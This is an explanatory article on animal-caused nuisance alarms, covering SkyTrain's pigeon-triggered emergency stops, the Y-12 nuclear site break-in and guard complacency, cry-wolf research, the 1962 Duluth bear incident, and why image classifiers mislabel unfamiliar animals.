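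The trial cost $18,000. At that rate, a full year at six stations would cost $156,000, or about $1,100 for each of the 142 trips that birds delayed in 2017, even if the falcons prevented every delay. That may still be reasonable. When a train carrying 200 people stops for 10 minutes, they lose a combined 33 hours, so TransLink would pay about $33 for each hour saved, and less if full trains behind it are also delayed.

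But it's not clear that the falcons prevented any delays. The published counts cover only pigeons. They come from the man who supplied the falcons, and include no stations without falcons for comparison. Bryan said TransLink still had to look at what had happened to the alarms. In its 2019 notice, TransLink mentioned the falcon project but didn't say whether there had been fewer alarms.

The notice was about a feeder that TransLink and the BC SPCA, an animal welfare charity, had installed at VCC–Clark station as a different approach. It dispensed OvoControl, a contraceptive bait for birds. Each pigeon needs five grams a day. TransLink cited studies from elsewhere in which pigeon numbers fell by 50% to 90%.

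The trial later grew to eight stations and included a comparison group, which the falcons were never tested against. For *Humane pigeon population management using avian contraceptive OvoControl® P*, a 2021 University of British Columbia master's thesis, Xenakis put the contraceptive in the feeders at four stations and plain cracked corn in those at the other four. Trail cameras recorded the birds from March 2020 to March 2021. Pigeon numbers rose at the stations with corn and did not change at the stations with the contraceptive.

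The drug therefore seems to have prevented an increase, but the feeders may have caused that increase by supplying food. A third group of stations with no feeders would have given TransLink the fairest comparison. A year is also short for this method, because the drug stops eggs from developing but does nothing to adult birds. Audubon's *Cities Are Testing Birth Control to Solve Pigeon Problems* gives a typical pigeon lifespan of two to seven years, and in it Xenakis says that contraception seems to stabilise populations rather than shrink them.

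Xenakis also found that stations with more pigeons had fewer track alarms, contrary to the assumption behind the programme. She suggested that nesting behaviour might be the reason, and a pigeon sitting on eggs does break fewer beams than one that keeps flying in and out. The feeders might also have drawn birds away from the rails. Eight stations are too few to rule out the effect of other differences between them, such as the type of sensor, and the trial ran through the first year of the pandemic, when far fewer passengers were around to drop food or other objects. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat a falling pigeon count as proof that trains will stop less often.

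Results in other cities have been mixed. Audubon reports that the same drug reduced some colonies in Barcelona by about 55% over three years and had no apparent effect on others, probably because people were feeding the birds. A pigeon that misses the bait for a few days becomes fertile again. The researchers Audubon interviewed thought that getting people to stop feeding pigeons would do more than the drug, and one said, according to many studies, cutting the food supply alone should halve a population.

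Other railways have begun trying to drive larger animals off the line. In 2026, the train manufacturer Alstom and the company Flox were running a trial in Sweden, and SNCF, the French national railway, was running one in Normandy. SkyTrain's experience suggests that such trials should count stops or collisions as well as animals, and last long enough to show whether the animals get used to the deterrent or come back once it is gone.

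### What the stops cost

The most direct harm is to people standing in the train. The Ubyssey's *Tackling TransLink's pigeon problem with birth control* quotes a BC SPCA spokesperson as saying that a young boy broke his arm when a pigeon nest on the track caused a sudden stop. The 2014 review doesn't count falls. At the later rate of about 3,300 emergency brakings a year, one injury per hundred stops would mean about 33 injured passengers a year.

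A second danger of a long stop is that passengers get out and walk. In both of the July 2014 breakdowns, some passengers opened the doors after about half an hour and left along the walkway beside the track. Neither breakdown began with a track intrusion alarm (a circuit board failed in the first, and an electrician's screwdriver caused the second), but both show how people react when a train stays stopped.

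The control centre then had to assume that people were near the rails and cut the power to that section, which stopped the fans and air conditioning in every train there. The day was warm, and the heat gave passengers in those trains a reason to leave too. McNeil Management Services warns that a delay of 5 or 10 minutes can grow to hours in this way, and that recovery can take more than an hour when people leave just one train. Nobody was hurt on either day, but a system that stops trains to protect people on the track had created a risk that hundreds of passengers would walk beside it.

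A stop for a bird normally ends well before the half-hour mark. But if the attendant takes 20 minutes to arrive, only about 10 minutes remain, and a second alarm at another station could use those up. The review recommended enough staff to reach any station within 10 minutes and any stopped train within about 20, partly so they would arrive before passengers let themselves out.

It also estimated the cost of the alternatives at about $1 million a year for more staff, $5 million for cameras along the whole system, and $10 million for a better intrusion detection system. McNeil Management Services thought TransLink might be able to put off buying new sensors if staff could check the track by camera. TransLink later ordered cameras. Daily Hive's *New LCD displays with next train arrival times coming to SkyTrain platforms* describes 265 of them for the track areas at stations, intended to shorten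 the response to intrusion alarms.

Cameras and staff can only shorten the wait after the train stops, so they would not have prevented the boy's broken arm. Preventing that kind of injury requires fewer alarms, or a way to identify the cause of an alarm before the train brakes.

### What the stops protect

As of October 2026, SkyTrain still has sensors that trigger the emergency brakes when they detect something entering the track area, but this does not always save a person who enters. *Report highlights need for SkyTrain safety supports* (Campbell, 2026) covers figures from TransLink and the regulator Technical Safety BC on 122 incidents between 2016 and 2025 in which a person came into contact with a train. About 77 of these happened in the track area, and about 36 of those (47%) were fatal. The safety systems were "operating as designed" in every case.

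Even when a sensor works perfectly, the train may have too little room to stop. A train's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. A train that enters a station at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second) and slows by 1.5 metres a second every second needs about 64 metres. If someone falls onto the track 30 metres ahead, the train is still travelling at more than 35 kilometres an hour when it reaches them. Stopping in 30 metres would take more than twice the deceleration, which would throw many more standing passengers to the floor.

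The 122 incidents are cases where someone came into contact with a train because it failed to stop or stopped too late. They don't include anyone who dropped onto the rails and climbed out while a train stood 20 metres away. The figures therefore can't show how many people the system saved, which is the number that would justify stopping for pigeons.

Figures from Washington, DC, give a rough idea of how often an alarm is for a person. Someone trespasses on the transit agency's tracks there about every three days, or about 10 times a month, according to WTOP News' *Metro plans to add platform doors, barriers to Red Line* (2026). If SkyTrain had as many trespassers and 450 alarms a month, about one alarm in 44 would be for a person. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since the two systems differ in size and in how people behave on them.

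At those odds, each stop for a person would come with 43 others for birds, litter or faulty plates. Some of those 43 would cause a fall, but most would only annoy people. If the train carried on, some people on the track would get out in time. But when a SkyTrain does hit someone in the track area, the person dies nearly half the time, which is much worse than a bruise or even a broken arm. Unless the stops cause far more injuries than anyone has reported, stopping looks like the right choice for SkyTrain as long as it cannot tell people from birds.

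The case has probably become stronger. The rate of contact incidents on the Expo and Millennium lines, adjusted for passenger numbers, was twice as high in 2023–2025 as in 2016–2019. If the rate rose because more people are entering the track, and the number of birds is about the same, an alarm is now more likely to have been caused by a person than it was when TransLink brought in the falcons.

### Trains with someone on board

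In the light rail tunnel under the Minneapolis airport, it can also be unclear what tripped a sensor, but the trains there have drivers. When Metro Transit replaced the tunnel's alarm system in 2022, it added sensors that detect movement near the underground station and flashing red signals at the entrances to warn drivers. A driver who sees the signal in time can stop outside the tunnel without braking hard.

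Intrusions there also seem to be much rarer than SkyTrain's 15 or so alarms a day in 2014, so the railway can send police through the tunnel after every deer or raccoon. With a better classifier, the police might know to expect a deer, which could save time, but the driver would still need to wait.

London's Docklands Light Railway has an employee on each of its automatic trains. McNeil Management Services estimated that doing the same on SkyTrain would add almost $20 million a year to the operating budget, twice the one-off price of the new sensors. The train would still brake first, but the employee could then check the track immediately and reassure passengers, which would prevent much of the waiting and stop some passengers from walking out.

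Toronto has both approaches. Its Eglinton line uses sensors like SkyTrain's to stop trains when someone enters the track, according to UrbanToronto (2025). CityNews' *TTC staff say they're advancing safety initiatives* (2026) reports that the transit agency is planning a pilot on its older subway lines, in which control centre staff receive an automated alert and check the cameras before deciding what to do. A pigeon should seldom stop a train under this system, but a person who has fallen would have to wait while an operator finds the right camera view.

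### Would platform doors help?

Platform doors are glass barriers at the platform edge that open only when a train is standing behind them. They keep people off the track, so the railway has less need to detect people there. Montreal's new REM, another driverless network, has platform doors.

Platform doors have been difficult to fit to SkyTrain because its trains don't all have their doors in the same places. Earlier studies found platform doors incompatible with the system. TransLink began reconsidering them in 2023. It told Global News that its *Trackway Intrusion Engineering Study* covers platform doors and other ways of limiting intrusions. The study had no published conclusion by autumn 2026.

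The trains are becoming less of an obstacle to platform screen doors. According to Daily Hive's *'Troubling' SkyTrain safety statistics renew focus on need for platform screen doors*, TransLink expects to retire the last of its oldest cars in 2027 or 2028 and the next-oldest model in the 2030s. The two remaining models differ only slightly in door spacing. A full installation on the two older lines may have to wait until those older trains are retired, unless a newer type of platform door can work with the current mix.

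The price is another obstacle. Toronto's estimate is around $50 million a station. At that price, equipping the 33 stations that the Expo and Millennium lines had in 2014 would cost $1.65 billion, or 165 times the 2014 estimate for better sensors. This is only a rough guide, since Toronto's stations are different and prices have risen. The TTC, which runs Toronto's subway, also rates its estimates for such equipment as "Class 5", the least precise grade that cost engineers use.

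Platform doors would do little to keep pigeons out of an open-air station. The barriers planned for Washington are about 5 feet 6 inches tall, so birds could fly over them, and even full-height doors leave the ends of the station open for trains. Fences beside a surface line are also open at the ends, so a deer can walk in along the rails.

Any reduction in stops for birds would be indirect. If passengers could no longer fall from the platform, TransLink could consider making the sensors along it less sensitive, or removing some, with much less risk of missing a person. It would probably still want the beams at the platform ends, where people can walk onto the track, and Bryan said birds fly through those too.

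Toronto is also considering a cheaper combination of track sensors and waist-high guardrails, at about $2 million a station. The guardrails have gaps where the train doors stop, so a person can still get onto the track. The sensors would therefore be necessary, and if they worked like SkyTrain's, trains would still stop for pigeons.

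## What happens when guards come to expect animals?

Unlike an automatic brake, a guard learns from earlier alarms. A guard who has checked hundreds of alarms and found only animals or nothing has good reason to expect the same next time, but that expectation will be wrong when an intruder comes.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. In 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. Early on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other anti-nuclear activists cut through its fences and reached the building that holds its bomb-grade uranium. A month later the Department of Energy's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, issued the official account, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

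The activists first had to get past a boundary fence on a ridge that had no sensors on it. Three more fences, all with sensors, surround the uranium building. Daniel Poneman, then the deputy energy secretary, described this layout at a hearing that September, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). He said guards should have arrived within a minute or two of the sensors going off.

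The sensors worked. A federal official wrote in a letter covered by Oak Ridge Today that the intruders set off many alarms. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 15*, the plant's alarm system received all of them.

An officer inside the building, next to where the activists were coming in, tried to find the cause with a camera he could turn and zoom. Two of the activists were on camera, already through the first fence and cutting the next, but he did not notice them. The rules did not allow him to assess an alarm with this kind of camera unless it was locked in position, partly because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing and stay out of its view. At the same time, another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside, although he had a gun port and a window to look through.

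The activists cut the last fence, defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. Officers assumed the people hammering were maintenance workers. They told investigators that workers often turned up in the dark without warning, though plant officials said there was a procedure for approving such work.

Nobody had promptly sent an officer to look. One drove up at around 4:30 a.m. He stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call from a supervisor and noticed the activists only when they walked over to surrender. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and took control. He later lost his job, but ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 22* reports that he still insisted in 2014 that he had followed procedure.

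Friedman told Congress that he could not discuss the timing in public. Gusterson (2015) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the activists waited at the building for half an hour.

Almost all the failures that night therefore happened at the assessment step. Federal inspectors had examined Y-12's alarm system two months earlier and concluded that it gave a high probability of detection. They may well have been right, if detection means only that an alarm sounds, but the inspection did not cover what the guards would do next.

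### Were animals to blame?

Friedman's written report doesn't mention animals. Its main passage on false alarms comes from a senior security official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees Y-12. The official thought false alarms, together with too much reliance on "compensatory measures", may have made the guards complacent. A compensatory measure is a substitute for broken equipment, such as sending an officer to look at a place a camera should cover.

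Two weeks later, Friedman testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that there had been a huge number of false alarms, due to "critters and squirrels and other things", and that he thought the guards had become somewhat numb to them. If animals caused most of these alarms, then most were nuisance alarms in the strict sense.

Huotari (2012), in *Y-12 security breach ‘obvious dereliction of duty’*, still wrote only that animal alarms "might" have numbed the guards, but later accounts were more definite. In 2015, the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that persistent false alarms, many of them from wildlife, had led the people monitoring the sensors to ignore them. Gusterson wrote that guards assumed every alarm was a false positive. None of these accounts gives a count of alarms by cause. The strongest claim also fits poorly with the official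 sequence of events, in which one officer tried to check the alarm and another eventually drove out.

The intrusion had many other causes. The fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of order for about six months. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical equipment, but Y-12 did not, so repairs could wait. Another security feature, which Friedman did not describe, was also broken. It would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because testers checked only that the equipment was sending a signal.

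Budget cuts had ended the nightly patrols inside the site, and the NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the building. One company maintained the cameras while another employed the guards. Guards often found out that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

The officer who silenced an alarm without looking out of the window is the best evidence for the cry-wolf effect. Looking would have taken him seconds, so broken equipment is no excuse. The officer with the camera made a different mistake. He took the alarm seriously enough to look, but failed to see what was on the screen. The hammering didn't involve an alarm, but the officers who heard it also settled on the harmless explanation they were used to.

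Broken cameras and nuisance alarms make each other worse, because without a camera someone has to check each alarm in person, and six months of finding squirrels would test anyone's patience. The NNSA official suggested something similar. A working fixed camera would probably have helped more that night than fewer squirrel alarms, since it could have shown an operator the activists at the first fence even if the operator expected an animal, provided the operator looked at the picture carefully.

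### After the break-in

Y-12 had started using a new alarm system, Argus, in May 2012, two months before the break-in. The company that ran the plant later suggested that the unfamiliar system may have hurt the guards' performance.

Argus also produced nearly 25% more false and nuisance alarms than the system before it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). Argus was more sensitive, and the plant had connected it to old sensors and wiring cabinets because there was no money to replace them. SkyTrain's alarms rose in much the same way when staff made the track sensors more sensitive.

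From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms that Y-12's operators handled in an average month. The operators told auditors that these alarms repeatedly distracted them. The auditors warned that such distractions could damage morale over a long period, and that managers had to keep the operators from becoming complacent.

The audit doesn't give the causes of the other 65% of alarms. Real intruders are extremely rare at the site, so most were presumably set off by things like authorised work, tests and staff opening doors. Nor does the audit separate animals from faults within the 35%. NNSA managers blamed the old sensors, which could mean that the sensors were failing or that they responded too readily to squirrels. The number of Y-12's alarms that came from animals is therefore still unknown, even after two federal investigations.

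Other sites would have trouble answering the same question. In 2017, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that staff at Hanford, the former plutonium site, were analysing false and nuisance alarm rates for only one of two alarm systems.

According to *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013), Y-12 repaired cameras and sensors, added patrols and alarm station staff, and tried to reduce the number of alarms. A review for the plant estimated that a full upgrade would cost around $300 million, about six times what Y-12 had spent on the project that brought in Argus. NNSA officials said the true cost was unknown.

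Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which had 150 missile silos, tried instead to keep animals away from its sensors. Richardson's ground squirrels set off alarms and dug tunnels that damaged the defences around many of the silos. ExchangeMonitor's *Air Force Base Dealing with Squirrely Perimeter Defense Problem* (2014), which relays a story from *Smithsonian Magazine*, describes the barriers that the National Wildlife Research Center was testing there. Researchers sank metal sheets into the ground to stop the squirrels from burrowing under the fence, covered the part above ground with slippery plastic so that they couldn't climb it, and filled trenches near the fence with pea gravel.

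This method is attractive because it keeps squirrels out without making the sensors less sensitive to people. The Air Force planned to install the barriers around the base if the trial worked. The article gives no results, no count of alarms before the trial, and no evidence of how Malmstrom's guards had been responding. So although it shows that squirrels can be a persistent problem at a nuclear site, it isn't evidence that they make guards careless.

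### Testing the cry-wolf effect

One break-in can't show how often nuisance alarms make people careless, because nobody knows how the same guards would have behaved with fewer such alarms. Experimenters can vary the alarms and keep everything else the same. They usually use "false alarm" for any alarm without a real problem behind it, so their results apply to nuisance alarms too.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms. In different conditions, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so when a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. Most of the other students answered all of the alarms or none.

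If the students couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, those who answered a quarter of all alarms would have answered only a quarter of the true ones. A guard at a fence who responded the same way would ignore three out of four alarms caused by intruders.

Matching is an odd strategy even for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. When only 25% are true, a person is right most often by ignoring them all.

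Missing an intruder is far worse than making a wasted trip, so a guard should weigh how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. In the earlier example of a fence with one intruder a year, one alarm in 385 is real. Checking every alarm is then worthwhile if a missed intruder is more than 385 times as bad as a wasted check, which is easily true for a building full of bomb-grade uranium.

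The students had no such building to protect, and their alarms were much more reliable than those at the fence, so we can't conclude that guards there would also match and answer one alarm in 385. Guards have orders to respond and may lose their jobs if they don't, but orders can't guarantee that they respond quickly or look carefully.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. In their experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target while watching for faults in a simulated system, with an automatic aid that was supposed to warn of the faults. For some students the aid tended to give false alarms, and for others it tended to miss faults.

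The researchers separated two kinds of trust. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means feeling free to do something else while it is silent. An aid that missed faults mainly reduced reliance, because students started checking for themselves. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both, and it hurt the students' overall performance more than missed faults did.

This suggests that a sensor tuned to catch every intruder may lead to fewer correct responses than a less sensitive one if it also reacts to every rabbit. A nuclear plant can't set its threshold from this result, though. The study was small, and missing a fault in a laboratory does far less harm than missing an intruder at Y-12. The students could also check the simulated system themselves, while a guard can do little to make up for a sensor that misses people at night along a long fence.

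Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. Wickens, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied recordings of aircraft movements around 495 alerts at American air traffic control centres. The alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or reacted more slowly. A strong cry-wolf effect should have caused at least one of these. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

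Controllers can do this because they are already watching the aircraft on radar and can judge an alert by what they see. A guard in a windowless room with a dead camera has only the alarm. The controllers' alerts were also right more than half the time, so the study can't show how they would behave if 99% were false.

*Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested the importance of being able to check more directly, in four laboratory experiments with 256 people in total. When participants had no way to check an alarm and no more than half of the alarms were true, most of them left a substantial number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could look up whether an alarm was true, even if doing so took some effort. How busy they were with other tasks also made a difference.

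This is the most useful result for a guarded site, because it suggests that repairing the cameras can reduce the cry-wolf effect even if animals keep setting off alarms. It also makes it harder to explain why the officer at Y-12 silenced his alarm. He had an easy way to check it, which according to the experiments should have made him much less likely to ignore it. Perhaps months or years of harmless alarms wear people down in a way that a laboratory session can't reproduce.

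Hospital wards come closer to those conditions. Gusterson compared the guards at Y-12 to nurses who ignore alarms from patient monitors, and two studies at an American children's hospital support him. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin, Zander and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work for a total of 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in the intensive care unit and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more alarms that needed no action a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

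In a 2017 follow-up, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues found that only about 0.5% of alarms needed action, which is close to the share of real intrusions among alarms at a fence with many animals. Nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond. They took about half as long if the patient had already had an alarm that needed action, and only about a minute for alarms warning of a potentially fatal heart rhythm. Nurses in their first year responded about twice as fast as more experienced ones.

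These nurses weren't randomly assigned to patients with many or few alarms, so other explanations are possible. A ward with many alarms is probably busy in other ways, and an experienced nurse may respond slowly because they can tell that a patient is fine. Still, the pattern is what the cry-wolf effect predicts. The nurses' quick response to alarms for dangerous heart rhythms suggests that more specific alarms might reduce the effect, but a fence sensor sends the same signal for an activist and a squirrel.

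None of these studies explains why the officer looked at the activists on his screen and didn't see them. A better explanation may come from *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, for which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who hardly ever find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

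Intruders caused far fewer than one in a hundred alarms at Y-12, so an officer who checked every alarm on camera might still have missed many intruders. This may not explain what happened in this case, since Gusterson gives a simpler account in which a guard was chatting instead of watching the picture. But because guards may miss intruders even when they look, a rule requiring them to check every alarm isn't enough by itself. One remedy is to stage intrusions often enough that guards sometimes find a person when they look.

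### The bear at Duluth

Guards can also make the opposite mistake and take an animal for an intruder. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw what was reportedly a bear climbing the fence. He took it for a saboteur, shot at it and raised the alarm.

The story comes from *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 book by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, says the book is based on research in American national security archives. Sagan retold the story in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could’ve Blown Up the World* (2021) and said he had found it through declassified documents and freedom of information requests.

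The guard's alarm automatically set off sabotage alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the system wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered fighters to take off and meet a Soviet attack. The fighters were F-106 interceptors armed with nuclear missiles for destroying groups of Soviet bombers. Their pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

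The guard, not a sensor, mistook the animal for a person. He saw it in the dark, at a time when he had good reason to expect sabotage. The alarm system passed on his conclusion without indicating how uncertain it was. People at Volk Field, who had not seen the shape on the fence, took the alarm to mean a Soviet attack. The only check was the commander's telephone call, which came after the order to take off.

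A shorter version of the story, NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, states as fact that the intruder was a black bear. The blogger Beach Combing (2014) doubts this in *Did a Minnesota Bear Almost Cause World War III?* He mentions a rumour that the figure was a serviceman who had come back late and was trying to climb in unnoticed, and he suspects the bear was a cover story. He also asks how anyone could later have worked out from the fence that a bear had tried to climb it. The question is fair, but he gives no source for the rumour. Black bears climb well, so the official explanation is at least possible.

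In *Duluth*, bhenry (2007) asked about the bear on an internet forum for people who had worked with the F-106. Tom Rivers, who had been responsible for one of the aircraft, replied the following year that he remembered the klaxon sounding one night at Duluth itself and eight nuclear-armed fighters taxiing out, until an order came by radio to turn back. He was certain that no car had chased them. A day or so after the alarm, he heard secondhand that a black bear had got into the fuel storage area.

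Rivers's memory is weaker evidence for the bear than it seems. He didn't see the bear, and he was writing more than 45 years later in a discussion that had begun with the bear story. His version also differs from Sagan's on where the aircraft were, how they were stopped and where the bear was. Both versions could be partly true if the klaxon sounded at both bases. The bear is plausible but unproven. The wiring fault at Volk Field matters just as much if the figure was a serviceman who was late.

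The danger was real but easy to exaggerate. The aircraft were interceptors, meant to defend American airspace, not to bomb Moscow. Sagan said it would still have taken many steps to reach all-out nuclear war, but he worried about armed aircraft in which a single pilot controlled a nuclear weapon. If the interceptors had taken off, their pilots might have mistaken an American bomber or an airliner for a Soviet aircraft.

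Another member of the forum couldn't see why a bear would cause such alarm. He had served at Griffiss Air Force Base in New York, where sensors on the fence guarded bombers loaded with nuclear weapons. He wrote that whenever security staff answered an alarm there, the cause turned out to be a deer, a raccoon, a stray dog or a large crow. Guards with that experience would probably have been slower than the guard at Duluth to shoot at a shape on the fence, but they might also have been slower to stop a saboteur.

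## Why do image classifiers fail on animals they were not trained on?

On 3 July 2026, Stuart Thomas, communications director of the British train operator LNER, posted a photograph of a snake crossing a railway line. He wrote that an automated inspection system on an LNER train had flagged the snake as a rail defect. The Romanian news channel Antena 3 reproduced his post. Railway PRO's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect* says the incident caused no reported disruption.

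The mistake was harmless because the system only advises people. LNER's *Keeping customers moving* (2026) describes equipment on two of its fleets that constantly checks the track and overhead lines and reports possible damage to engineers. If it reports a snake as damage, an engineer only has to look at a picture. Mistaking damage for a snake could be much more serious. According to Railway PRO, a track defect in Cambridgeshire caused over 10,000 minutes of delays in January 2026. A week later, the software found a minor fault near Retford early enough for engineers to repair it overnight. If it had classified that fault as a snake, they might not have gone to look.

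Neither Thomas nor Railway PRO explains how the software classifies images, so the exact cause of the mistake is unclear. But a typical image classifier makes this mistake easily because it can only assign labels from a fixed list, and a list made for rail inspection is unlikely to include snakes.

### Choosing from a fixed list

A classifier first turns a picture into a long series of numbers, called features, which depend on things like edges, textures and shapes. It then combines the features into one raw score for each category on its list. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

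share of category i = e^(score of i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all categories

Suppose a classifier has four categories (deer, person, cow and vehicle) and receives a picture of a kangaroo. These raw scores are invented:

| Category | Raw score | e^score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| Person | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Cow | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |
| Vehicle | −1 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Total | | 65.1 | 100% |

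The classifier labels the kangaroo a deer with 84% confidence. It cannot answer "none of these" because its confidence scores for the four labels must add up to 100%, whatever is in the picture. The 84% means only that "deer" fits much better than the other three labels.

Softmax also discards the information that would show a bad fit. If every raw score were 10 points lower, the picture would match all four categories far worse, but the shares would stay the same because each value in the third column would shrink by the same factor.

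Doubling the raw scores, on the other hand, raises the share for "deer" from 84% to 98%. Training tends to make scores larger because it adjusts the classifier to increase the correct label's share, and once that label is ahead, scaling up the scores increases its share further. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) notes that trained networks tend to be overconfident even about objects missing from their training data.

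Software can also miss an unfamiliar animal entirely. Software that has to find objects as well as name them usually checks many boxes within the picture. Most of these contain nothing of interest, so it often has an extra category for background. If the box around the kangaroo scores 5 for background, the shares become 70% background and 26% deer, with the rest split between the other labels. A system that reports only objects with a share above 50% then reports nothing. Training can make this more likely because anything unlabelled in the training pictures counts as background, so if some of those pictures had unlabelled kangaroos in the distance, the software has learned to ignore kangaroos.

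On the road, mislabelling an animal may do less harm than failing to detect it. A car that brakes for deer will also brake for a kangaroo it labels as a deer, but it may not brake for a kangaroo it does not detect.

### New animals, new places and bad pictures

The simplest cause of these errors is that the animal is missing from the training data. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and nearby countries, is a common training set for driving software. Researchers usually train on 19 of its categories, which include road, vegetation, person, car and train, but no animals. A network trained only on these categories has to assign each part of a cow to one of them.

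Animals that are on the list but rare in the training pictures cause a milder form of the same problem. Classifiers generally make fewer errors on a category as they get more examples of it, and the number they need depends heavily on where the test pictures come from.

The clearest evidence for this comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps, which are cameras that heat or movement triggers, in the American Southwest. They trained classifiers on pictures from 10 of the sites and tested them both there, on different days, and at nine new sites. The categories were the same at both, so the classifiers didn't have to deal with any new kinds of animal. These are the shares of pictures they got wrong:

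| What the classifier received | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the part containing the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| The same part, counting a series of pictures as correct if any one of them was | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Errors more than doubled at new sites in every row. Beery and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were mostly matching patterns, including patterns in the background. If most of the bobcat pictures come from a camera that faces a certain rock, a classifier can do well at that site by learning to recognize the rock. In the researchers' example, a commercial recognition service correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture but failed to label a cow on a beach.

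Cropping the pictures removed most of the background, but errors still more than doubled at new sites, so the background can't be the whole explanation. The new sites also had different lighting and camera angles, and some had different types of camera. Cropping did cut errors by more than half, but some of that improvement may have come from making the animal larger in the input, since the classifier shrank every picture to 299 by 299 pixels.

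More pictures from the same places didn't solve the problem. The classifier correctly identified 80.6% of the cropped pictures from new sites when trained on a quarter of the available pictures per site, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. It needed about 500 training examples of a category to reach an error of about 5% at familiar sites, and about 10,000 to reach the same error at new ones, measured across all possible thresholds. Beery and colleagues expected training on many more than 10 sites to narrow the gap.

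Finding animals was easier than naming them. For software that only had to draw a box around each animal, average precision, a score that rewards finding more animals with fewer wrong boxes, fell only from about 77% at familiar sites to about 71% at new ones. The gap almost disappeared when the software could use a whole series of pictures. This is encouraging for a railway that only needs to know that something large is on the track. But to find 95% of the animals, the researchers had to set the threshold so low that only about 1% of the boxes were right. The same trade-off between missed animals and false alarms makes fence sensors hard to set.

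The networks in this study are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but the problem remains. *WildIng* (2026) tests a model designed to cope with a change of region, using the same pictures and others from the Serengeti.

A new region usually has new species as well as new backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapsed in new regions for both reasons. They proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a local classifier on fewer labelled pictures. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes a competition that tested models in a region with species absent from the training data. The organisers concluded that the best models of the time could not handle this kind of change.

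The third cause is that many pictures show the animal poorly. Beery and colleagues found six common problems in the 2018 study: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, objects in the way, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body was visible. In one series of pictures, the classifier labelled a bobcat in an unusual pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. The next picture showed only a blurred tail, and the last was empty. The classifier already had a bobcat category, so adding one would not have helped.

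Software also misses animals when the picture is poor. The study shows birds and an opossum that went undetected because they were small, camouflaged or badly lit. The software's highest confidence in each of these pictures was below 0.2, so a system with an ordinary threshold would have reported nothing.

Distance is a particular problem for vehicles, which need to react while an animal is still far away. A deer 1.5 metres long that spans 50 pixels appears at about 33 pixels per metre. By the IAEA's guidelines for security cameras, that is enough to detect that something is there, but about a quarter of the resolution needed to tell an animal from a person.

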